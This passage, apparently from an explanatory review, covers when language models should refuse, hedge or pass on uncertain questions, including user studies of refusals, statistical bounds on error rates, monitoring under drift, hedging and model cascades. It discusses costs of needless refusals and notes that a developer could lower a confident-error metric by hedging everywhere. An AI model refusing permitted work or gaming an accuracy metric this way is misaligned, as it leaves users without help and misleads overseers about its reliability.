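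*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about where people go. AVA is a research assistant that answers only from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. If the reports do not support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

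Most of those interviewed welcomed the refusals. One took them as a sign of a gap in the research, and another rephrased the question until AVA answered. But two saw them as a shortcoming, and one of the two said they would go to Google after repeated refusals. A different user turned to Perplexity, an AI search engine, when the reports did not cover a question. One user, by contrast, tried AVA after finding a false statement in ChatGPT's output.

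These users write policy papers and work on development projects, where a false figure can do harm, so they may tolerate refusals better than most people. Those who agreed to an interview may also have liked the tool more than others did. Karnatak and colleagues estimate how much time regular users saved with AVA, but not how much time they lost to refusals or how accurate their next source was. Without those two numbers, we can't use the formula above to calculate a threshold for a real system.

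### What users think of refusals

Satisfaction is easier to measure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with answers prepared in advance. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The other groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a brief explanation, and the rest of their answers were half right and half wrong. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

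They preferred right answers to wrong ones by about 0.75 points, and wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Refusals without an explanation averaged 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the average to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no significant difference when there were four.

The participants rated refusals worse than errors, but they had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. They did not take a medicine or submit a report based on it, and they gave their ratings before any harm could appear. The experiment therefore measures how much people dislike refusals, but not how much errors harm them, and its ratings don't justify a rule of never refusing. Nahar and colleagues cite another experiment in which people accepted more than half of the false answers that an AI-generated persona gave to unanswerable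 questions, so a satisfied user may well be misinformed. A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings could train it to guess.

Participants also rated the accuracy of a system's answers about the same whether or not it sometimes refused. Refusing did not make the systems in the experiment more accurate, since half of their answers were wrong in every condition. A real system that refused mainly when it would have been wrong would be right more often when it answered. Users might learn to trust such a system over time, but an experiment with 18 questions and a fixed error rate cannot test whether they would.

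Overall satisfaction fell only slightly when refusals were rare and explained. Across all 18 responses, it averaged 3.21 with two explained refusals and 3.38 with none, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People who disliked uncertainty more gave refusing systems lower overall ratings.

### Staff time and help not given

In a company or a hospital, a refused question may go to a member of staff. Lei and colleagues justify their refusal price by assuming that only a fixed number of refused questions can be handled this way. They treat the price as the value of being able to handle one more, which economists call a shadow price.

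In the dollar example, suppose staff can take 400 refused questions and refusals have no other cost. The system should refuse all of group C and 100 questions from group B. Room for one more refusal would save $2.50, the average loss from answering a question in group B, so the refusal price is $2.50. If staff could take 600 or more, the system could refuse everything outside group A and the price would be zero. A team's refusal price can therefore be higher during a rush than on a quiet day, even if its wages do not change.

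This calculation does not include wages. At $60 an hour, five minutes of work costs $5, as much as a right answer is worth in the example. A correct answer from the staff member offsets part of that cost, so the net cost depends on how good the human answers are.

A refusal can also do harm when the user has nobody else to ask. A person who gets no answer about a dangerous drug interaction may take both drugs, or may wait for advice when waiting is dangerous. Refusals may therefore do the most harm on the same questions where errors do. With a penalty of 20 for an error and none for a refusal, the confidence threshold for answering is 95%. If the penalty for a refusal is 10, the threshold falls to 48%.

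*UtilityBench* cannot represent such cases because it uses the same refusal price for trivia and medical questions. Zellinger and Thomson allow the price to vary by application but do not estimate it. For high-stakes uses, the most serious gap in the evidence is that none of these studies measures the harm from withholding help.

### Can providers afford to refuse?

Companies that sell access to language models may lose users if their models refuse too often. Commentators raised this objection soon after OpenAI's September 2025 proposal to penalise errors. IDM's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* asks readers to imagine ChatGPT replying "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, when its users expect confident answers to almost anything. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that providers are often unwilling to lose so many correct answers to refusals.

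The satisfaction ratings give this argument some support, but the 30% is doubtful. IDM describes it as a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper's analysis of uncertainty in training data. In the version that Kalai and colleagues later published, the nearest figure is a hypothetical in which 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text. That figure doesn't estimate how many everyday requests a model should refuse, since many requests, such as those to edit a letter or write a program, don't ask for an obscure fact.

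Providers already sell models that refuse many hard questions, so refusing when unsure is compatible with having a commercial product. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of SimpleQA questions without any added check, and in OpenAI's own tests gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52%. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

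The proposal also allows the level of caution to vary with the question. IDM quotes a 75% threshold, which corresponds to a penalty of 3 for an error and none for a refusal. For casual questions, where the penalties might be 0.5 for an error and 0.3 for a refusal, the decision rule lowers the threshold to 13%. A provider could use that threshold for trivia and a much higher one for medical advice, if it can tell the two kinds of question apart.

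None of this shows how many users a provider would lose. Neither the satisfaction experiment nor the AVA interviews provide data on whether people leave a service after refusals or after discovering errors, and providers have little reason to publish their own figures.

A provider's best threshold may also differ from its users'. A user bears most of the harm from an error and may never trace it to the model, but notices a refusal at once and may leave the provider. Suppose a provider gains 5 cents from a right answer, loses 5 cents from an error and loses 4 cents from a refusal. The provider's best threshold is then 10%, so it would answer all three groups in the example. A user with the earlier values of $5, $20 and $2 would want a threshold of 72%. Legal liability shifts some of the cost of errors to whoever deploys the system, but on Zellinger and Thomson's assumptions, only about one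 wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a claim.

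## Setting a confidence threshold and keeping it valid

A system should give an answer only if the probability that it is right is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors and refusals are. If one error does as much harm as four right answers do good, and a refusal does neither, the threshold is 80%. But the answers a model gives with 80% confidence may be right much less often than that, so a developer needs to set the threshold using questions whose answers people have checked. Even a well-chosen threshold can fail later, when the questions or the model change.

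### From sample questions to a threshold

For a deployed system, the procedure has six steps.

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, ideally from real users, and have people establish the right answers. Include unanswerable questions in the proportion in which users ask them.
2. Record an answer and a confidence score for every question, even those the system would refuse. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this by asking a model for its best guess after each refusal, which also reveals how many right answers the refusals withhold.
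3. Plot the risk–coverage curve.
4. Choose a threshold, either from the prices or from a cap on risk.
5. Test that threshold on questions that played no part in choosing it.
6. After launch, keep checking samples of new answers.

If the curve is flat, no threshold will help. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, a tool called bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine citations overall and 5.6% of those on which it gave a verdict, so letting it skip doubtful cases did not make its warnings more reliable.

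A developer who calculates the threshold from how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal needs confidence scores that match the real chance of being right. To get such scores, Terven and colleagues asked a model whether its answer was true and measured how strongly it favoured "True" over "False". They then used 500 checked answers to fit a curve that converts this measurement into a probability that the answer is right.

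The developer can also skip the conversion, try every threshold on the sample and keep the one with the highest total value. This requires only that confidence ranks the answers well. The chosen threshold will look slightly better than it is, because the developer picked it for its results on those questions. The test on fresh questions corrects for that.

### Starting from a price or from a cap

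A penalty for each error is the better starting point when the developer can estimate the harm from errors and refusals, and when each error does harm separately, as in much customer service. The system can then decide whether to answer each question on its own merits. A cap on the error rate is better when a contract or regulator sets a limit, when users need to know how far to trust an answer, or when people can't agree on how large the penalty should be. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses a cap and looks for the threshold that gives the fewest refusals for a given tolerance of risk.

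Under a cap, whether the system answers a doubtful question depends on how many easy ones it receives. A 10% cap lets the system in the 1,000-question example answer 100 questions from group B. If group A were twice as large, the cap would allow 200, even though each of those answers would still have a 30% chance of being wrong.

The developer also has to decide whether the cap applies to all questions, as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, or only to those the system answers. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of those answers wrong would meet a 5% cap on all questions, so a cap on the answers given is safer for anyone acting on them.

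### How many answers a guarantee needs

A low error rate in a sample may be luck. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of a system's answers are wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that *n* answers would all be right is 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 accepted answers, all of them right. The minimum rises to 93 if one answer is wrong and to 124 if two are.

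These numbers include only answers above the threshold, so a system that answers 40% of questions needs about 150 questions to produce 59 answers. A system that meets the target can also easily fail the smallest test. With a true error rate of 3%, it would get all 59 answers right only about 17% of the time.

The general calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. With *e* errors among *n* accepted answers, the bound is the error rate *U* at which the chance of seeing *e* or fewer errors is exactly *δ*, where 1 − *δ* is the desired confidence. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) gives it as

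*U* = Beta⁻¹(1 − *δ*; *e* + 1, *n* − *e*)

which most statistical software can compute. In the 1,000-question example, group A has 20 errors in 400 answers. The observed rate is 5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 7.2%, so the developer could promise an error rate below 7.5% but not below 5%.

This bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries many and keeps the best may pick one that did well by luck. Zong and colleagues therefore divide the 5% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold among the 101 thresholds they try. With that correction, certifying a 5% error rate takes 149 answers without an error instead of 59. The *Symmetry-Aware* paper searches its candidate thresholds without a correction, so its 90% confidence applies to each threshold separately and may not hold for the one it selects. The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on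 one sample and apply the bound to it on another.

Zong and colleagues applied their corrected procedure to GPT-5 mini on PopQA. They chose thresholds using a fifth of the questions (about 2,850) and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results with their full prompt.

| Cap on wrong answers | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | – |
| 20% | 16% | 14% |
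| 30% | 43% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 34% |

The system stayed within every cap, with about six points to spare. The guarantee requires this margin, so the system answers fewer questions than it could if it were allowed to reach the cap. At the 10% cap no threshold passed, so the system refused everything. Refusing everything meets any cap, so a certificate is of little use unless the developer also reports coverage.

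Zong and colleagues blame the failure at the 10% cap on the small sample and the correction for multiple thresholds. A larger sample might not have helped much. Under the 20% cap, the system gave only answers with a stated confidence of at least 94%, and 14% of those were still wrong.

### A worked case: checking quotations

Language models sometimes misquote scripture, a serious error for a religious reader. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (ICML 2026), Rushdi, Khan and Akengin let systems refuse to answer when checking quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the recorded sayings and deeds of Muhammad. The 2025 competition they drew on required every system to label every quotation.

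They combined the verdicts of seven model runs and used the level of disagreement as the confidence score. When the runs differed too much, the system gave no verdict. They set the threshold on a calibration sample from a 60/40 split, using a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for trying several thresholds.

When the system withheld 44% of its verdicts, 94% of the others were right. For every 100 quotations, that means about 53 right verdicts, 3 wrong ones and 44 left for a person to check. The observed error rate was therefore 6%, but the bound allows for a higher one. With 6 errors in 100 verdicts, the upper bound would be between 11% and 12% before any correction. With 60 errors in 1,000, it would be a little over 7%.

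The system beat the best competition score after withholding 14% of its verdicts, but the competitors had to label the doubtful cases too, so this does not show that it was better at checking quotations. The scores also came from different data because the competition's test labels were not public, and Rushdi and colleagues use the competition scores only as reference lines.

### Conformal risk control and what it cannot certify

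Conformal risk control extends this approach to partial errors, such as getting two of five names in a document wrong. The developer caps the average error, uses a labelled sample to compute an upper bound on that error at each threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the cap. The method assumes that new questions come from the same source as the sample, but nothing about how the model works or how good its confidence scores are.

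In a June 2026 study, Kotte tested when the method can certify anything, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six kinds of confidence score. With caps from 5% to 20%, this gave 716 combinations. Three versions of the upper bound certified 51, 72 and 80 of them, or 11% at best. Most of the successes were in settings where the errors varied little, such as extracting data into a fixed format, where models made few errors. In the 628 settings with more variation, which covered most question answering, the best version certified eight.

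The certificates were reliable when they were available. No certified combination exceeded its cap on the test questions, and over five repetitions only about one in 400 did.

The main obstacle was that the models were wrong too often. If a share *μ* of all answers is wrong and the cap is *α*, then a system must refuse at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the questions, even if it refuses only errors. In the 1,000-question example, where 30% of answers are wrong, a 5% cap requires refusing at least 26% of questions. The example's confidence scores are imperfect, so the system would actually have to refuse 60%. On Natural Questions, where Kotte's models averaged 80% wrong answers, a 10% cap requires refusing at least 78%. A developer can do this calculation before building anything, and if the minimum is too high, the options are a better model or a looser cap.

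Part of the failure came from the bounds. The simplest of the three needs 600 flawless answers to certify a 5% error cap with 90% confidence, while the Clopper–Pearson bound needs 45. Two datasets had only 400 questions, 240 of them for calibration, so the simplest bound could not have certified a perfect model at 5%. Kotte needed more general bounds because answers to some tasks could be partly wrong. For answers that are simply right or wrong, a developer should use the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound.

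### When the questions or the model change

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. With a 10% cap on the error rate, the actual rate exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 such transfers. The models got 40% to 84% of the new questions wrong, and a sample of easier questions did not show that this would happen. When Terven and colleagues moved a filter from TriviaQA to Natural Questions without adjusting it, the filter scored worse than refusing every question.

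Kotte tried adjusting the threshold after each observed error, but this adaptive method also exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 transfers. It worked better when the questions changed gradually, reducing violations from 15 of 25 cases to one. However, the update formula as printed lowers the confidence threshold after errors, which would let more doubtful answers through. This may be a misprint, but it makes the adaptive method's results harder to rely on.

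A stricter monitor stayed within the cap on all 16 transfers. It refuses whenever it cannot certify the current error rate, and it needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. Kotte proves that a system that gets this feedback only for the answers it gives cannot guarantee a cap under arbitrary changes, unless it never answers.

Few developers can check every answer, but they can have people check a random sample of the given answers to see whether risk has risen, and a random sample of the withheld ones to see whether the system is refusing too much. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 given answers would contain ten or more errors less than 3% of the time, so that result is a good reason to investigate. A developer who repeats the check every month for a year would still have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. A sudden change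 in the refusal rate is another warning sign, and developers can detect it without checking any answers.

A new model or prompt also requires a new threshold. Zong and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-5 mini. To certify the same 20% cap, they needed a stated confidence of 92% with one prompt, 88% with another and 94% with the third. A provider that updates a model without notice can therefore invalidate a customer's threshold, even if the new model can answer more questions correctly.

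### Averages and strict settings

A guarantee about the average error rate can hide a group of questions where the system does badly. Suppose 40 of the 400 answers in group A concern drug doses and 12 of those are wrong. The other 360 include 8 errors, so the overall error rate is 5%, but 30% of the answers about doses are wrong. To prevent this, the developer has to test important groups separately, which takes more data. Certifying ten groups at 5% with 95% confidence overall requires at least 104 answers from each, all of them correct.

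Averages can also hide poor performance at the setting a developer plans to use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors, which are models that judge whether a document supports an answer. They measured the share of unsupported answers each detector caught (its recall, in a different sense from the one used so far) and the share of supported answers it wrongly flagged (its false-positive rate).

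One detector, a version of Llama-3-8B that reasoned before each verdict, caught 82.9% of unsupported answers at its default setting but also flagged 17.3% of supported ones. When the researchers moved the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of supported answers, it caught only 35.4% of unsupported ones. Under that 1% limit, the share it caught ranged from 3.0% to 57.4% across six datasets.

The table applies these rates to the 1,000-question example, assuming that the system withholds whatever the detector flags.

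| Detector setting | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| Default | 579 | 51 | 92% | 58% |
| At most 1% false positives | 693 | 194 | 78% | 69% |

The strict setting keeps nearly all the right answers but lets through almost two-thirds of the errors. A developer who saw only the detector's 83% average accuracy would not expect that.

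Reasoning made models more accurate overall but generally worse at the 1% setting. In a related task, detecting unsafe text, a detector caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As a model reasons, its confidence moves towards 0% or 100%, even when it is wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. No threshold can separate errors made with near certainty from correct verdicts given with the same confidence. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered most of the benefits of both.

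### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Another way to change how often a model refuses is to state the penalty for an error in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. They call a test that does this an open rubric. Their version gives partial credit for refusing. If a right answer earns full credit, a refusal earns 75% and an error earns none, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is the same if a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and a refusal scores 0.

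The table uses their SimpleQA results to compare stating the penalty with running the consistency check. It shows the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with a stated penalty of 1.

| Model | Neither | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 46% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 22% | 21% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 14% | 17% |

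For Grok and Claude, a sentence in the prompt worked about as well as the check, which needs a second answer and a comparison. The check worked better for the other two models, and combining the methods worked best for all four.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, which means they did not refuse often enough. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the prompt told the model to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

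In their I-CALM prompt, Zong and colleagues state the scores, ask the model for a numerical confidence, and list five general principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and a refusal earned 0.4, so a model should have answered only when it was at least 70% likely to be right. If the models had done this accurately, no more than 30% of their answers would have been wrong.

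| Model | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong with a confidence threshold at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 52% | 57% |

All three models exceeded 30%, and their refusal rates differed widely under the same prompt. Compared with a threshold on the models' stated confidence, I-CALM was better for Llama, about equal for Gemini and worse for GPT-5 mini. The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in refusal quality, measured as the share of wrong answers refused minus the share of right answers refused. That average combines gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, so it is of little use for predicting how another model would do.

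GPT-5 mini also didn't adjust its answers as the stated numbers implied it should. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong either way. Raising the reward for a refusal from 0.4 to 40 should have made it refuse everything. The share of wrong answers fell to 29%, but the model still gave about two-thirds as many right answers as before. A penalty in the prompt can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but the developer has to measure the result on checked questions, just as with a threshold. Such a penalty may have even less effect on models trained to refuse, whose answer rates can be hard to change through a prompt.

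The developer of a single-purpose product, such as one that answers questions about drug interactions, can put the penalty in the instructions that accompany every question. The objection that real users rarely state a penalty is therefore weak for such products. It is stronger for a general assistant, which may get both trivia and medical questions from the same person.

A general assistant has to infer the penalty from the question, and an open rubric doesn't test that ability. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing it by leaving the penalty unstated and scoring each answer by the harm an error would do in that context, though they note that this harm is hard to assess. *UtilityBench* is one such test. Until models infer the stakes more reliably, a provider could use a separate program to sort questions by how harmful an error would be and apply a different threshold to each category. Each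 category would need enough checked answers to set its threshold.

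## Alternatives to a plain refusal

A system that is unsure of an answer can give it with a warning, give only the parts it is sure of, or pass the question to a search tool, a larger model or a person. In the 1,000-question example, refusing to answer the group C questions may be better than stating the answers as fact but worse than one of these alternatives. However, readers may ignore a warning, and the tool, model or person that receives the question may be expensive or wrong.

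### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A system can then give its uncertain answers with a phrase such as "I think" or "I might be mistaken", which presents the wrong ones as hypotheses for the reader to check. Refusing to give uncertain answers would withhold the correct ones too.

The warnings are informative only if they follow the model's own uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. They measure the model's confidence in an answer by asking the question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers do not contradict it. They then measure decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the answer based on its wording alone, which another language model estimates. For a response with one claim,

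faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model says that someone was born in 1961, and four of ten repeated answers contradict it, so its confidence is 60%. "It was 1961" sounds almost certain and scores about 0.6, while a version that sounds 60% certain scores 1.

Averaged evenly over all levels of confidence, leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score about 0.75 by the same formula, even though Yona and colleagues rightly dismiss uniform hedging as uninformative. A good score should therefore be accompanied by evidence that the model's wording varies with its confidence. The score also can't show whether a hedge is better than a refusal, because,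 as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains, the calculation leaves out questions the model declines.

Developers can train models to hedge in ways that better match their confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues match hedging phrases to probability ranges taken from research on how people understand those phrases. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), fine-tuning with this method improved the match between hedges and confidence. Yona and colleagues warn that such training examples, like refusal labels, go out of date as the model learns. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

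Untrained models are still poor at conveying uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites Harsha and colleagues, who found that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when a warning may matter most.

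### Does a hedge solve the problem or rename it?

If the system in the example answers groups A and B plainly and hedges group C, it makes 110 confident errors, the same number as when it refuses group C. But users still receive 300 false answers. Yona and colleagues defend the new definition by comparing the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a guess. The comparison is fair when the user can act on the difference between a plain answer and a hedged one. But a developer could lower a hallucination rate that covers only confident errors by adding hedges everywhere, so that rate should appear next to the total error rate.

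Hedging also does nothing about errors the model makes consistently, many of which even a perfectly faithful model would state with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can correct them. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA gives only a rough idea of how common they are, because it used just two answers per question. About a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two-thirds of those made by Claude Opus 4.5.

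Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging avoids the discrimination problem, since a model only has to express its own uncertainty and doesn't have to separate true answers from false ones. That makes the hedge easier to produce, but every answer in group C would carry the same warning, and the reader would still have to find out which 110 of the 300 were right.

Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal does not cover creative work, and that in a long answer a model can limit its hedge to a single date or line of code. This would make hedges less annoying. Whether readers make good use of them has to be tested in experiments.

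### What readers do with a warning

The wording of a warning seems to affect how much people rely on a model. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when they began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal phrase about "an uncertainty" had less effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites this result and also tests numerical and visual warnings.

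In one study, 192 US adults with degrees but no medical occupation received eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer prepared by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in its reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

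| Display | Final answers right | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People accepted about half of the model's wrong answers without a display, and at least as many with one. Highlighting made them agree with the model more often. When shown scores for each step, participants checked less, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, even though they were less confident in their own answers.

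The scores may be partly to blame. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, and note that such scores are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. A faithful warning might work better. The experiment also can't show whether people would have done better with no answer, because no group received refusals.

### Giving part of the answer

A long answer often mixes reliable claims with doubtful ones. Deleting the doubtful claims, as in the clinical summaries discussed earlier, also removes any true information in them. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) instead replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones. For example, Google's chatbot Bard claimed in 2023 that the James Webb telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. This was false, but the vaguer claim that the telescope had taken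 pictures of such planets would have been true.

Their method splits an answer into separate claims and asks the model for its confidence in each. For each claim with confidence below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions. An exact date of birth might become a month and year, then only a year. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into readable text.

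To measure coverage, Goren and colleagues estimate how much information the new text retains. The information in a claim is

*I* = 1 − ln(number of entities that fit the claim) ÷ ln(number of entities of that type)

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information that deleting it would lose.

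Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions about 38 subjects. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The full method's areas were only 7% to 8% smaller on average than when the model rewrote each doubtful claim freely. When the model revised the whole answer at once, risk at the same coverage was about 11 points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on the other questions.

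The method relies on the model's confidence, so it leaves in false claims that the model is highly confident about. The extra steps take time, and the vaguer claim may be useless, as when a patient who needs an exact dose learns only that the dose is low. Human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer texts to the originals, but Goren and colleagues caution that medical and legal uses need their own tests.

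Flagging a doubtful claim keeps all of its detail. The model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* can flag individual claims instead of refusing the whole answer, and in this mode its ratio of right to wrong claims improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. That ratio does not show how many right claims it flagged. The usefulness of flags also depends on how readers respond to them. In the medical experiment, where highlighted words were a kind of flag, some participants used them to decide what to check, but the group as a whole became more trusting.

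A system can also tell the user where to find the answer. The 56% figure for links suggests that people follow such pointers, but some participants in that experiment complained that links did not work. A model that invents facts can also invent sources, so a developer should check that each link works and leads to the answer.

Benchmarks can discourage partial answers even when they reward refusals. Robertson and colleagues give one point for each correct fact out of three requested, one point for refusing the whole question, and nothing for a wrong or omitted fact. A model that knows two of the facts and admits it doesn't know the third gets two points, and guessing the third can only raise its score. If it knows only one fact, stating just that fact gets the same one point as refusing.

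### Passing the question on

Of the ways a model can hand off a question, search often takes the fewest resources, and it can raise both precision and recall when it finds the right document. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should decide when it searches and how much weight it gives to what it finds. They cite research showing that current search agents look things up too often, but they do not measure the savings from their own approach.

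There is more evidence for cascades, which send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is too low. The last model in an ordinary cascade can refuse. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, also let the small model refuse. The small model answers if its confidence is above one threshold, refuses if its confidence is below a second, lower threshold, and otherwise passes the question to the larger model.

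This saves money because the same questions tend to be hard for models of different sizes. Suppose the large model would refuse 30% of questions, and the small model refuses a fifth of those first. If the large model would also have refused four in five of the questions the small model refuses, the small model refuses 7.5% of all questions. The overall refusal rate rises from 30% to 31.5%, and if the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the total cost falls by 6.75%.

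Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks. They chose thresholds to minimise

loss = share of errors + *λ*₁ × running cost + *λ*₂ × share of refusals

for many combinations of the two prices, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. On average, early refusal lowered running costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the refusal rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. The combined loss fell by 2.2%.

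The 5.0% is a relative change, from an average error rate of 13.7% of questions to 13.0%. If refusals rose by 4.1 points and errors fell by 0.7, right answers must have fallen by about 3.4 points, so the cascades lost roughly five right answers for each error they avoided. Early refusal is therefore mainly a way to save computing costs. With the values used earlier (a right answer earns $5, an error costs $20 and a refusal costs $2), these average changes would lose the company about $112 per 1,000 questions before any saving. Even if computing costs 10 cents a question, a 13% saving is only $13 per 1,000 questions. A cascade tuned to those values would refuse early much less often.

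The gains were largest where computing was expensive and refusals did little harm. On TriviaQA, early refusal made the loss 2.0% worse on average, and 17% worse when GPT-4o mini passed questions to GPT-4o. A perfectly tuned cascade could avoid this by never refusing early. The thresholds came from only about 300 examples, which may have been too few.

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) add a person at the end of the cascade. In their main experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first, and either it or an 8-billion-parameter model estimates whether the answer is right. They measured how much accuracy the cascade gained for each unit of extra computation, compared with sending every question to the larger model.

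When the larger model did the checking, the best method gained 118% more accuracy per unit of cost on easy school science questions and 38% more on harder ones. On two sets of medical questions, it gained 6% more on one and 4% less on the other, both within the margin of error. When the small model checked itself, 15 of 16 results were worse than sending everything to the larger model, though many of the differences were small. Because the system runs the check on every question, a check that can't identify the wrong answers adds more cost than it saves.

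The human part of the experiment is less informative. Fanconi and van der Schaar used the dataset's correct answer in place of a person's reply, so the "expert" never made a mistake, and they set the penalty for a handover at a tenth of the penalty for an error. Under these assumptions, the cascade did better than either model alone on three of the four datasets. Their rule calls on the person when the confidence estimate is unstable, not when it is low, so the system would still show the larger model's answer if that model were reliably estimated to have a 37% chance of being right, as in group C.

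### What to do with group C

The dollar values let us compare these options on the 300 questions in group C. For the hedge, we assume that checking an answer costs the company $2, the same as a refusal, and always reveals whether the answer is right. A customer who ignores the hedge treats the answer as fact. We also assume the accuracy and cost of each handover.

| What the system does with group C | Value to the company |
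|---|---|
| Answers plainly | −$3,250 |
| Refuses | −$600 |
| Hedges, and every customer checks | −$50 |
| Hedges, and half the customers ignore it | −$1,650 |
| Asks a larger model, 90% right, 5 cents a question | $735 |
| Asks a larger model, 60% right, 5 cents a question | −$1,515 |
| Asks staff, 95% right, $5 a question | −$375 |
| Asks staff, 95% right, $8 a question | −$1,275 |

Refusing is much better than answering plainly, but a hedge is better still if every customer heeds it, because it preserves the 110 right answers. If more than about 17% of customers ignore the hedge, refusing is better. The medical experiment gives little reason to expect the share to be that low, at least with today's confidence scores. If an error cost only $5, answering plainly would be better than refusing, so the hedge would be better than refusing even if every customer ignored it.

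A handover is worth at least as much as a refusal when the next source's chance of being right, *q*, satisfies

*q* ≥ (*L* − *r* + *k*)/(1 + *L*)

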